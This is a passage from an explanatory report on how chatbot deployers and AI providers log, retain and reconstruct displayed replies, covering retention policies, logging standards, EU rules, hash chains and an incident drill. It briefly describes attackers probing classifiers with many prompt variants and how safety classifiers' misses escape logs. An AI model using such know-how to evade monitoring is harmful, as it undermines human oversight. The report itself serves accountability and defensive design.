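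If the chatbot replies "See our current charges" and links to a web page, a copy of the reply doesn't include the charges. The firm would also need a dated copy of the page and, if the page showed different charges to different customers, the version shown to that customer.

A retracted reply is harder to classify. Suppose the brokerage's filter acts only after text appears, so "Selling is free." stays on the screen for two seconds before the app replaces it with an apology. On a plain reading of Rule 17a-4, the firm sent both texts and should keep both, because the paragraph on communications has no exception for retracted messages.

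## What do AI companies, standards and laws keep now, and why is displayed text often missing?

Most companies that run chatbots aren't brokerages, so they largely decide for themselves how long to keep the chatbots' replies. They may keep a safety verdict much longer than the text it describes. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, for example, states that when the company's automated systems flag a consumer's chat with Claude for breaking its usage policy, it keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

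### An inquiry in the third year

Suppose a woman asks Claude about her medicines on 1 March 2026, and the safety systems flag the chat. She gives one reply a thumbs-down and then deletes the conversation. On 1 September 2028, an inquiry asks what Claude told her.

| Record | Usual latest date | What the inquiry could find |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the chat, if nothing had flagged it | 31 March 2026 | Nothing |
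| Text of the flagged chat | 1 March 2028 | Nothing |
| Data stored with her thumbs-down | 1 March 2031 | Perhaps the reply she rated |
| Classification scores | 1 March 2033 | The scores |

These dates are upper limits, and Anthropic may delete the records sooner. If the woman hadn't rated a reply, the scores could be the only record of the chat for five years. Nobody could then check whether the classifier had been right, and she would have no text to help her dispute a mistaken flag.

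Anthropic may keep chats longer to meet legal requirements, resolve disputes, or deal with violations of its policy. A complaint in the first two years might therefore lead it to keep the text, but one made in September 2028 would probably come too late. The chat might also still be in the woman's own history if she never deleted it.

Anthropic's article doesn't explain why the company keeps scores longer. One likely reason is that a score reveals far less about a person than a conversation does. Scores can also help show a pattern without the text, as in the Raine case.

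### Text that the classifier missed disappears first

The limit is shorter for companies that build on Claude through its API. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. For flagged chats, the limits are again two years for the text and seven years for the scores.

Under both policies, the classifier's verdict affects how long the text is kept. Suppose Claude sends 100 dangerous replies through the API in a month, and the classifier flags 80 of them. Two months later, Anthropic may still have the 80 flagged replies but will normally have deleted the other 20, so someone searching the stored text for the classifier's mistakes would find none of the dangerous replies it missed.

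This policy is sensible for enforcing rules against misuse, because the company keeps the chats it may need to act on, but it makes failures of the safety system hard to investigate. The most useful evidence of such a failure is the text that the system let through, and the company deletes that text soonest. The deployer may have its own copy, but only if it decided to keep one before it knew anything was wrong.

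### Customers who ask for no copy at all

Some business customers want Anthropic to keep none of their prompts or Claude's replies. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the company doesn't store either after returning the reply, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. OpenAI offers approved customers a similar arrangement, as Ezell and colleagues note.

Even under a zero data retention arrangement, Anthropic may keep flagged chats for up to two years, and anything the law requires it to keep. The arrangement doesn't cover Anthropic's consumer apps or most of the chat products it sells to businesses.

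It also applies only to the provider. A clinic could build a chatbot on Claude, arrange for Anthropic to store nothing, and keep every reply on its own servers. But if the clinic's log contained only verdicts, neither the clinic nor Anthropic would have the text of an ordinary reply by the time a patient complained, even if both had followed their policies exactly.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic limited its zero data retention arrangement. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention of all prompts and outputs for what the company calls Mythos-class models and for later models of similar ability. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models. A customer with zero data retention must turn storage on before using a covered model, unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception.

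Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and each may look harmless by itself. A classifier needs the earlier requests to detect the pattern, so they must be stored for a while.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when a safety system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic designed the retention rule to detect misuse, but the stored text could also help with other incidents. If a Mythos-class model had written the reply to the student who felt hopeless, the text would still have existed when her family asked about it two weeks later, but it would normally have been deleted if they had asked after five weeks.

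The family would also need to know whom to ask. The cloud company keeps the stored data if the deployer uses one of these models through Amazon's Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, and Anthropic keeps it if the deployer uses Anthropic's own API. Neither copy would include changes the university's software made afterwards.

Anthropic also offers business customers a Compliance API for accessing records of how their organisation uses Claude. Some records are kept longer than others.

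| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Activity Feed | 6 years |
| Chats, files and projects on claude.ai | As long as the organisation chooses, unless a user deletes them sooner |
| Transcripts of sessions on users' own machines | 6 years by default |
| Transcripts of sessions in the cloud | No default limit |

The feed could last almost six years longer than a chat that an employee deleted after a week. The Compliance API also leaves out sessions on users' machines that have zero data retention. An organisation relying on the API for evidence would need to check which staff sessions it covered.

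### What logging software records by default

Deployers often build their logs with ready-made software, and its defaults can matter as much as a provider's policy. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, the data programs send out about their own operation, so a company can combine records from different suppliers. In OpenTelemetry, a "span" describes one operation, such as a call to a language model.

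OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for such a call. The following examples come from the list.

| Field | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.response.model` | gpt-4-0613 | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | stop | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | "Weather in Paris?" | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | "The weather in Paris is currently rainy with a temperature of 57°F." | Opt-in |

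Under these conventions, logging software shouldn't capture messages unless the developer asks for them. A developer who accepts the defaults will know which model answered, how many tokens it used and why it stopped, but not what it wrote. If Azure's filter stopped the reply, the log could record that decision as "content_filter" but wouldn't include the text.

Turning on the output field doesn't capture the displayed text either. OpenTelemetry defines the field as the messages returned by the model, but the software that fills it in usually uses the response the deployer's server received. If Bedrock had already replaced the model's reply with a stock message, the log would probably contain that message, labelled as the model's output. OpenTelemetry's fuller list of fields, *Gen AI*, has no separate field for what the user's screen showed.

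That list has no field for a guardrail's decision either. The closest match is an event that OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines for the result of evaluating a model's output. It can hold the test's name, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", an explanation, and the response's identifier. A deployer could use this event to record a safety verdict, but the identifier wouldn't show which version of the text the guardrail checked. The pharmacy's reply to Mrs Shah went through three versions, and all three verdicts would have the same identifier.

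The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are unfinished. Their section on streaming contained only the word "TODO" in a version from before June 2026, when the project moved them to a separate repository. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. Because the fields may change, deployers have to record which version of the conventions their logs follow.

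Guardrail makers have added their own fields. A Microsoft library records a guardrail's decision, the reason for it, and findings with a category, a severity and a score. It can also record the text before and after the check, but only if the developer opts in. Microsoft's sample code records a hate speech finding with a score of 0.95 and a denial with the reason "Blocked by policy", but it doesn't record the text.

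NVIDIA's guardrail software also records the guardrail's decisions but no prompts or replies by default, according to NVIDIA's *Capturing Prompt and Response Content*. When a developer turns on text capture, the software keeps the model's reply and the text it returned to the caller under different names, so that other software won't confuse the two. If the guardrail blocks a reply, one record contains what the model wrote and another contains the refusal.

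The software also saves the text that the caller receives, even if the stream ends early. If a user closes the page after 900 characters, the log can still hold the text that was sent. In that case, the software doesn't keep a separate copy of the model's partial output, so an investigator couldn't tell whether the model had written more than was delivered.

This comes closest to the record an investigator needs, but the "caller" is usually the deployer's server, so the log would miss any later changes made there or on the user's device. The software also discards the whole record without warning if nobody has configured where to send it.

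### What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act requires logs and incident reports, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include some AI systems used in education and employment, but usually not ordinary shopping chatbots.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes Article 12 as requiring providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, so that regulators can verify that the systems operated as intended and met their obligations. A provider could achieve much of that by logging timestamps, versions and verdicts, but a regulator who wanted to know whether a chatbot had misled a job applicant would also need a record of what the chatbot told the applicant.

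An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives companies more time to comply with the Act's high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Garrigues, another law firm, says the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

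White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the extension covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act. Article 12 is in that chapter. Article 73, the main article on reporting serious incidents, is in Chapter IX, so the reporting duty may not have been postponed by the same amount.

According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A deployer that only uses such a model has no duty under Article 55.

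A duty to report an incident gives a company a good reason to keep the displayed text but doesn't require it to. A company could report that its chatbot had given dangerous advice based on a user's complaint, without having a copy of the advice. As the three law firms and two papers describe them, none of these duties requires companies to keep the displayed text. In this respect they are less strict than the US rule that requires brokerages to keep copies of what they send.

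Future reporting forms may have the same gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a form whose section on the AI system covers the model's name and version, how people were using it, how the deployer had set it up, and what safeguards it had. That section has no separate space for the reply the user received. Someone filing a report could quote the reply in one of the descriptions, but might just write "the chatbot gave unsafe medical advice", and an investigator would have to take that judgement on trust.

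### Why would a company choose not to keep the text?

Privacy is probably the best reason not to keep displayed text, since it would often reveal what users had asked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. Investigating incidents can be a legitimate purpose, but a company would find it hard to justify keeping every reply forever in case one mattered.

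The problem is worse when many engineers can read the telemetry, which they use to find out why a service is slow. If a deployer adds replies to the same records, all those engineers can read customers' conversations. NVIDIA advises deployers to protect such records as they would any other store of conversations. For live services where privacy or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the telemetry.

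Stored text can also be stolen. A service that sends a million replies a day has 30 million at risk if it keeps each for 30 days, and 730 million if it keeps each for two years. A thief who stole only the verdicts would still learn something sensitive, such as which users had triggered a self-harm flag, but far less than from the conversations.

Contracts can also rule out copies. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their documents, and zero data retention lets it use an AI provider without breaking that promise. Anthropic offers hospitals a different arrangement, which relies on encryption, access controls and audit logging instead of immediate deletion. This suggests that a company can sometimes keep sensitive text and still protect it well enough.

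Litigation gives companies reasons both to delete conversations and to keep them. A company that has deleted conversations under a routine policy has less to hand over when lawyers or police ask for them. But it may need the text for its own defence, as OpenAI did in the Raine case.

Users are divided in the same way. Someone with a complaint wants the company to keep the conversation, while someone who has deleted an embarrassing one wants it gone. Anthropic promises to remove deleted chats from its storage within 30 days but reserves the right to keep them longer if the law requires it. A court order to preserve everyone's chats would help the first user and harm the second, who might have nothing to do with the case.

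Displayed text costs less to store than full logs, so cost is a weaker reason not to keep it. OpenTelemetry's input field holds the whole chat history sent to the model, and an app usually sends that history again with every new question. Suppose a conversation has 20 questions of 500 characters each and 20 replies of 1,500 each. A log of every call's input and output would contain 420,000 characters, because it would repeat the early messages up to 20 times. The conversation itself has only 40,000 characters, 30,000 of them in the replies. A company that rejected full logging as too expensive could still afford to keep the replies.

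These are strong reasons not to copy every conversation into an engineering log and leave it there, but weaker reasons to keep no copy at all, especially for the first few weeks, when many complaints arrive. Some deployers are missing the text simply because nobody changed the default setting.

### What do researchers want companies to keep?

Three recent proposals deal with AI incidents, but none of them asks for a record of the user's screen.

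Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, are concerned with institutions. They compare nine incident-reporting systems from industries where safety is critical and identify seven choices that a designer has to make:

- the policy goal
- who submits and receives reports
- which types of incident to report
- whether to include near misses or only actual harm
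- how to enforce reporting
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report

These seven choices determine whether an investigator hears about an incident at all, but none of them covers which version of a reply the company should have kept.

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers a language model from training to daily use. They are mainly concerned that companies often can't reconstruct which version was running, who approved it and what changed. Each entry includes a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an old entry, the hashes no longer match, and an auditor can find the first mismatch.

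For live conversations, the trail can hold hashes and redacted summaries, and point to fuller logs kept under stricter control. The team's demonstration software records a hash of each response and, optionally, a short preview, which it can redact by default. It keeps one entry for each response and doesn't separate the model's text from the text shown on screen.

A hash can confirm that a copy of a reply is genuine only if every character matches. Suppose the server sent "Take `**one**` tablet" and the user's app displayed the middle word in bold. If the user typed out what the screen showed, without the asterisks, the hash would not match, even though the user had copied the words correctly.

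In an example that shows the limits of this approach, Ojewale and colleagues imagine a customer who follows a bank chatbot's advice about a mortgage and later learns that the product was unsuitable. They list the records the bank needs, which include the model version, prompt templates, settings and approvals, but not the chatbot's reply. They acknowledge that the bank would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to learn why this customer received unsuitable advice. If those logs lacked the reply, the bank could show who had approved the chatbot but might have to rely on the customer for what it said.

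Ezell and colleagues' list of records comes closest to what someone investigating displayed text would want. It covers both the generated and the delivered text, but not what the user's device displayed.

As a compromise on privacy, they also suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs while companies keep the complete logs for investigators who need them. Companies would store the complete logs for a fixed initial period and extend it if investigators needed more time. The period would be longer where an incident is more likely or would be more serious, such as when an AI agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money.

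Anthropic's policy extends the retention period when a classifier flags a problem, whereas the proposal from Ezell and colleagues could extend it because of the setting, before anything had gone wrong. For example, a bank chatbot's replies about mortgages would be kept longer even if no classifier had flagged them, so the records would include any dangerous replies that the classifier had missed.

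Some AI agents that operate a web browser already keep activity logs made up of snapshots of the pages they visited. These snapshots show what the agent was working with, not what its user saw. If an agent booked the wrong flight, the company might have an image of the airline's booking page but no record of the chat window where the user approved the booking.

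## How could a deployment record what was displayed, and what would that prove?

Archivists distinguish the data a computer stores from the document a person sees. Duranti and Thibodeau (2006), in *The Concept of Record in Interactive, Experiential and Dynamic Environments*, call them the stored record and the manifested record. A paper letter is both at once, because a clerk files the same sheet that someone read. An electronic letter is stored as bits, which software turns into a page each time someone opens it. An error in that step can produce a different document from the same bits. For a chatbot, the delivered text is a stored record and the displayed text is its manifestation.

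An archive preserves an electronic record by preserving the ability to reproduce it, and Duranti and Thibodeau found a precedent in medieval Europe. Notaries often wrote only the particulars of a sale, such as the parties, the date and the property, on the folded corner of a parchment. They kept the standard wording for each type of transaction in a separate book. If an heir wanted the deed a century later, a notary combined the two and wrote it out in full, using the wording from the year of the sale. Similarly, an investigator needs the version of the app that a user had, so a company that keeps its replies but not its old apps can't fully reproduce what the user saw.

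VanMap, the City of Vancouver's map system, had neither part. Each update overwrote the old data, and staff sometimes changed how the system organised it, so nobody could reproduce a map from before the change.

Even a perfect reproduction cannot show a record as its first users experienced it. *Archival Diplomatics of Digital Records* (Duranti, 2010) includes this goal in a list of possible purposes of preservation and marks it "impossible". A company can realistically aim to document what its software displayed and what the user did next.

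### What you see is what you sign

The designers of digital signatures have a similar problem. A digital signature is a code that a signer's software calculates from a document's bits and a secret key. Others can use it to check who signed and whether the bits have changed since. The designers' slogan is "what you see is what you sign". In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call it "intrinsically wrong" because signers see only a representation of the bits, and the person who checks the signature may see a different one.

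Lioy and colleagues propose a more precise requirement. Let F_S be everything the signer's computer does to turn the document into a page, and F_V everything the verifier's computer does. Then

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where ≡ means that the two pages have the same meaning. They don't have to look identical. An order sent by fax is still valid if the copy is blurred, provided that it is complete and unambiguous.

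For a chatbot, the user takes the signer's place and the investigator takes the verifier's. They can see a reply in different fonts and the requirement is still met, but not if the user's app treats the tildes in "Take 1~2 tablets every 4~6 hours" as strikethrough marks and crosses out part of the reply, while the investigator's software shows it plain. A signature on the reply would be valid in both cases because the characters are the same.

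In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, by getting people to sign instructions different from those displayed on their screens. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that at least three people had to approve each transfer from the affected wallet, using a web page supplied by another company, Safe. The thieves altered the page's code so that when a signer approved a routine transfer, it substituted different instructions, obtained a signature for those, and then restored the original details. The signatures were genuine, but the instructions they authorized gave the thieves control of the wallet.

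Rivas and colleagues had to infer what the signers saw. They assume the web page displayed the intended transfer, and they could only give examples of what the signers' separate approval devices might have displayed. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the altered code disappeared from Safe's storage two minutes after the attack, but that investigators confirmed it from files Chrome had saved. A chatbot company that recorded only "app version 4.2" would not notice such a change, because the altered code could still report the same version number.

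### A minimal record for one turn

Suppose a tenant tells the housing association's chatbot, "The boiler's pilot light has gone out and I can smell gas." The model replies, "Relight the pilot light, then open a window." Following this advice could ignite the gas. A filter flags the reply only after it is on the screen, and the app replaces it with a stock message.

A usable record of this turn could fit in one table. The record would also include a turn identifier and the app version, here web app 4.2.1.

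| Field | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Relight the pilot light, then open a window." | "Leave the building and ring the gas emergency line." |
| Source | Language model, version 3.1 | Stock message 6 |
| Cache | Not used | Not used |
| Verdict on this text | Dangerous advice, 0.94 | None |
| Rules behind the verdict | Policy 12, classifier 8, threshold 0.80 | None |
| Server began sending | 19:02:10.0 | 19:02:12.1 |
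| First words on the screen | 19:02:10.3 | 19:02:14.6 |
| Whole text on the screen | 19:02:11.1 | 19:02:14.6 |
| Server ordered removal | 19:02:12.1 | No order |
| App removed the text | 19:02:14.6 | Still there when the tenant closed the page at 19:06:30 |

An investigator could work out that all of text A was on the screen for 3.5 seconds. Its eight words take about two seconds to read at four words a second, so the tenant had time to read the advice. From the server's times alone, the investigator would estimate that A was available for 2.1 seconds, but its first words were on the screen for 4.3 seconds because the app was slow to carry out the order.

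The record also shows that the "dangerous advice" verdict applied to A and that no classifier checked B. If the app had supplied A from a cache, the cache field would describe the hit, including the original question and verdict.

These fields would also have shown which of the six histories produced the log entry "self-harm, 0.91, filtered". If the guardrail had withheld the student's reply, the reply would have no display time. If the guardrail had been in detect-only mode, the reply would have a display time but no removal order. The source field would show whether a rewrite layer or a fallback model had written the replacement. If an old app had ignored the removal order, the record would contain the order but no removal time.

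A missing removal time doesn't prove that the text stayed on the screen, because the phone might have removed the text and then lost its connection before sending its report. The record therefore needs separate values for "unknown" and "not removed".

Text B has its own column, so it doesn't overwrite text A. InterPARES, the research project behind Duranti and Thibodeau's work, calls this quality "fixity", meaning that people change a record only by appending an update or creating a new version. Duranti suggests preserving changing records by keeping either a copy of each version that appeared or the last version with a log of the changes. If the housing association kept the last version and a log, the log would have to contain A's wording.

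Timestamps from two devices can conflict. If the tenant's phone were five seconds slow, A would seem to appear before the server had sent it. The app can avoid this by measuring time from the arrival of the first words, and reporting that the whole text appeared after 0.8 seconds and was removed after 4.3 seconds. Both durations then come from one clock, and the server can add its own time when it receives the report.

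Separate fields also make the record much easier to search. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a logging system for AI agents, partly by looking up guardrail decisions. A query that used the log's fields returned only relevant entries, while 1.3% of the results from an ordinary text search were relevant.

### Five ways to capture the display

The display times in the table come from the app, which is one of several possible sources. Another is session replay, software that records a page's structure and every later change to it, usually with the user's clicks and scrolling, so that someone can play back the visit.

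| Method | What it supports | How it can mislead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's copy of the delivered text | The server sent these words. | The app may have cut, altered or never displayed them. | Storing and protecting the text |
| Confirmation from the client | The app reported displaying and removing the text at these times. | A faulty or altered app can send a false report, or none. | Adding reports to every version of the app |
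| Re-rendering from the text and a saved client | This version of the app turns this text into this page. | The old version may not run, and the user's settings may have differed. | Keeping every release in working order |
| Screenshot | The screen looked like this at one moment. | It misses every other moment, and people can edit pictures. | Large files with a lot of private information |
| Session replay | The page changed in this order. | It redraws the page from the browser's description, so fonts and pictures may differ. | Storage, and close tracking of the user |

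US courts have evaluated several of these kinds of evidence. A company that wants to enforce its online terms must show that it gave customers adequate notice, which often means showing what was on their screens.

In January 2021 the dating app Bumble added a clause that sent disputes to private arbitration instead of court. It told users by email and with a "blocker card", a notice that covered the app until they clicked a button to accept. Harsh Alkutkar, who later sued Bumble, denied seeing either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Time to Rethink Amending Online Agreements* (2022), the trial court found the email insufficient because Bumble had not tracked whether users received or opened such messages. A chatbot log that holds only delivered text likewise doesn't show whether the user saw it.

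In *Alkutkar v. Bumble, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit agreed with Bumble that a user had accepted its terms, without requiring a record of the click itself. Bumble's app showed a "blocker card" that would have prevented the user from swiping or making purchases until he accepted, and someone with Alkutkar's login and device had done both in March 2021. The ruling is not a precedent, and Bumble had to show only that acceptance was more likely than not, but the reasoning is sound. If an action is impossible until a notice has appeared, a record of the action is good evidence that the notice appeared.

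A chatbot company could use this method for a few important messages. If the pharmacy had given Mrs Shah the wrong dose, its app could show the correction and wait for a tap before accepting another question. Requiring a tap for every reply would annoy people, and they would soon tap without reading.

Bumble's screenshot of the card, as it appeared in the trial court's opinion, showed a button marked "I agree", although the parties apparently accepted that the button had said "I accept". *Amending Your TOS?*, a post on Eric Goldman's internet law blog, argues that Bumble should have had a dated screenshot that it could authenticate.

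Eventbrite, a ticket seller, lost a similar argument because it could not show the right version of its screens. In the Northern District of California's *Snow et al v. Eventbrite, Inc* (2020), the judge noted that the company generally offered one screenshot from January 2016 and one from 2020. The customers said they opened accounts from January 2018 onwards and bought tickets from December 2019 onwards. Eventbrite's engineers could no longer run versions of its phone app from before 2019, so they could not take new screenshots of them.

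Eventbrite presented one picture as the screen a customer had seen in August 2019, but it included a "Continue with Apple" button that, by Eventbrite's own account, first appeared in April 2020. The customers also complained that the company had cropped its pictures of the checkout page. They said the order button stayed fixed while everything else scrolled, so a buyer could press it before the notice came into view. Nobody could have checked that claim from the page's text alone.

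Other companies have had the same trouble. In *Dawson v. Target Corporation* (2025), the same court would not let Target use screens from 2022 to prove what a customer had agreed to in 2014. PayPal relied on copies from a public web archive, according to *If You Don't Keep Good Records* on Eric Goldman's blog. One copy showed how people signed up by email, but apparently none of the customers who sued had signed up that way.

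A deployer can prepare for this cheaply by saving each release of its app, along with whatever the release needs to run, and taking screenshots of the main screens on the day of release. At 200 kilobytes each, 100 screenshots from each of 50 releases take up one gigabyte. But the notices in these cases were the same for every user of a given version, whereas a chatbot's reply may appear only once, so re-rendering it also requires the saved text of the reply.

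Who is most likely to forge a record depends on how it was made. A user can change the words on a web page with the browser's built-in tools, then take a real screenshot of the altered page. A company can edit its own database. Evidence is strongest when two parties with opposite interests hold matching copies, such as when a customer's screenshot shows the same text as the company's log.

Most deployers would probably do best to save the delivered text, a short confirmation from the client, and the app's releases. The confirmation can report when text entered and left the visible part of the page without recording keystrokes or mouse movements. Screenshots and session replay are more useful in tests with invented customers, where they can reveal a rendering fault without exposing anyone's conversation.

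### How much storage would it take?

Suppose a service handles 10 million turns a day, and each turn produces a 200-byte verdict, 2 kilobytes of text and one 200-kilobyte screenshot.

| What the company keeps | One day | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 2 GB | 60 GB | 730 GB |
| Text | 20 GB | 600 GB | 7.3 TB |
| Screenshots | 2 TB | 60 TB | 730 TB |

At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, a year of text would cost $146 a month to store, and a year of screenshots would cost $14,600 a month. Backups, search and security would add to both figures. A service of this size could easily afford to keep the text.

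One screenshot per turn could also miss the most important moment. A screenshot taken at the end of the gas conversation would show only the stock message. To catch text A reliably, the app would have to take a screenshot about every second, or about five while text A was on screen. Five screenshots per turn would total 10 terabytes a day, and users would pay for some of the uploads through their phone contracts.

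### What can a hash prove?

A company that worries about storing the text of replies could keep a hash of each one instead. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns text of any length into a 32-byte code. The company can use the code to confirm that a copy of a reply is exact, but can't recover a deleted reply from it.

A log of plain hashes is less private than it looks, especially for short, standard replies, because people can guess the text. Suppose a clinic's chatbot sends either "Your test is positive." or "Your test is negative." A thief who steals the hashes can hash both sentences and see which one each patient received.

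A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret number into the calculation. A thief without the number can't test guesses, but anyone who has it can, so the clinic should store it separately from the log.

In a hash chain, such as the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose, each new code depends on the current entry and on the previous code:

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Deleting or changing an entry breaks the chain unless someone recalculates every later code. An employee who controls the whole log could delete entry 2 and recalculate those codes, and the log would show no sign of the change. To detect this, someone outside the company has to hold a recent code for comparison.

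Bindschaedler and colleagues publish such codes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. They calculate one code for each batch of entries. With 100 entries in a batch, publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries, so a company recording 10 million entries a day would pay $230 a day. Publishing one code an hour would cost a few cents a day, but a dishonest employee would then have up to an hour to alter an entry unnoticed. Companies that already share a trusted auditor can send the codes there instead, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that this may be cheaper and simpler.

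They arrange the codes so a company can prove one entry belongs to a batch without revealing the other entries. For a batch of 100, the proof needs about seven codes. The housing association could show a court the record of the gas conversation without disclosing other tenants' records.

In tests on simulated agent activity, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every case in which two people received different versions of the log. It raised no false alarms. Each entry added a negligible delay of 48 microseconds, but also 512 bytes of storage. Five entries for the gas conversation would need 2,560 bytes, more than the 2 kilobytes allowed for the text. A company could save space by putting a whole turn in one entry.

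An intact chain can still be missing entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues' guarantee covers only entries that reach the recorder, so if the app never reports that it displayed text A, the chain will be intact but have no record of the display. An intact chain can also contain false reports, and an attacker who has taken over the machine that writes the log can add as many as they like.

Chained entries can point to the conversation instead of containing it, as both Ojewale and colleagues and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommend. The company can then delete the text on schedule without breaking the chain.

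### How could a company keep less of people's conversations?

A company can answer the privacy objection in several ways, but each loses some evidence.

A deployment could keep text only for turns that a classifier flags, but it would then lose the dangerous replies that the classifier missed. Anthropic's shorter retention limit for unflagged chats has the same problem.

Keeping a random sample of unflagged turns helps a little. At 10 million turns a day, a 1% sample adds 100,000 texts, or 200 megabytes, a day. If the classifier misses 20 dangerous replies a day, the sample will include about six a month, enough to reveal a problem. But if a tenant disputes a particular unflagged reply, there is only a 1% chance that the company kept it.

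Encryption lets a company keep every reply without letting its staff read them. The housing association could store the encrypted replies and give the keys to an outside trustee, who would release a key only for an investigation. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each entry has its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of 1,000 receives three keys. However, the software calculates these keys from a single batch key, and anyone who obtains that key can read every entry in the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a court could compel an operator to hand over the batch key.

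Separately held keys also slow down an urgent inquiry, and the text is lost if the trustee loses the keys. To delete a conversation safely in this design, the association would have to delete the scrambled text itself, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate an entry's key after it is destroyed.

A third option is to delete all text after a short period, say 30 days, unless an incident puts a hold on it. This keeps replies that classifiers missed, but only for people who complain in time. The company also has a reason to be slow to place a hold when the text would embarrass it, so a complaint should start the hold automatically. The hold has to cover the client's reports and the app release as well as the reply. If the reply came from a cache, the hold should also cover the turns of everyone else who received that reply.

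The user could hold the copy instead. The app would give the tenant a transcript with the company's digital signature, and the company could then delete its own copy. Altering the transcript would invalidate the signature, and the company could not easily deny having issued a transcript it had signed. Numbering the turns would reveal any that the tenant left out.

But many people would never save the transcript or would lose it with their phone, and a violent partner might read it. A complete transcript would also include withdrawn text. In the gas conversation, that would give the tenant the dangerous advice again. The company could encrypt text A in the transcript and keep the key, so that the tenant would hold evidence that neither side could read alone.

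For a service that gives advice people may act on, encrypting every reply and keeping it for a few weeks, with automatic holds, seems the best compromise. A reply could be deleted before a late complaint arrives, and a thief who obtained both the text and the keys could read several weeks of conversations. But it is the only one of these designs that preserves unflagged replies through the period when people are most likely to complain, without depending on chance or on the user. The company could keep the verdicts and display times longer, but they are sensitive too.

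### A drill to test the records

A deployer can test whether its records work by staging incidents and trying to reconstruct them. The test needs only two groups of people, as long as they don't discuss it with each other.

1. The first group opens test accounts on several devices, including one with an old version of the app, and films the screens with a separate camera.
2. It runs 20 planned turns. They should include an ordinary reply, a masked one, a cache hit, an answer from a fallback model, a reply that the app withdraws, and one that breaks the app's formatting, such as "Take 1~2 tablets". In one turn the phone loses its connection halfway through. In another, the chatbot gives a harmless but plainly wrong answer that no classifier flags.
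3. Everyone waits until shortly before the normal deletion date.
4. The second group receives only what a complainant would give: an account name, a rough time and a vague description. From the company's records, it writes down what appeared on each screen.
5. The first group compares the answers with the film.

Waiting matters because a drill on the same afternoon would test the logs while the caches were still full and the engineers still remembered the settings. The second group should follow the company's normal procedure for opening encrypted text, so that the drill also tests the trustee.

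The second group passes if, within one working day, it gives the exact wording and order of every text that appeared, including withdrawn text, and matches each verdict to the version of the text it applied to. Its display and removal times should be within half a second of those in the film. For the turn with the lost connection, "unknown" may be the right answer for anything after the phone stopped reporting.

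Twenty successes would be encouraging but weak evidence about ordinary traffic. Even if the 20 turns were a random sample, a system that failed on 14% of turns would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. With 300 random turns, a system that failed on 1% would have about the same chance. A company could automate a test of that size with simulated users and screen recordings, and leave the 20 awkward cases to people.

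Any wrong answer given with confidence should fail the whole drill, even if the other 19 are right. If the second group reports that the tenant saw only "Leave the building and ring the gas emergency line", but the film shows the earlier advice on the screen for 3.5 seconds, the company would have given a real inquiry the same false account.
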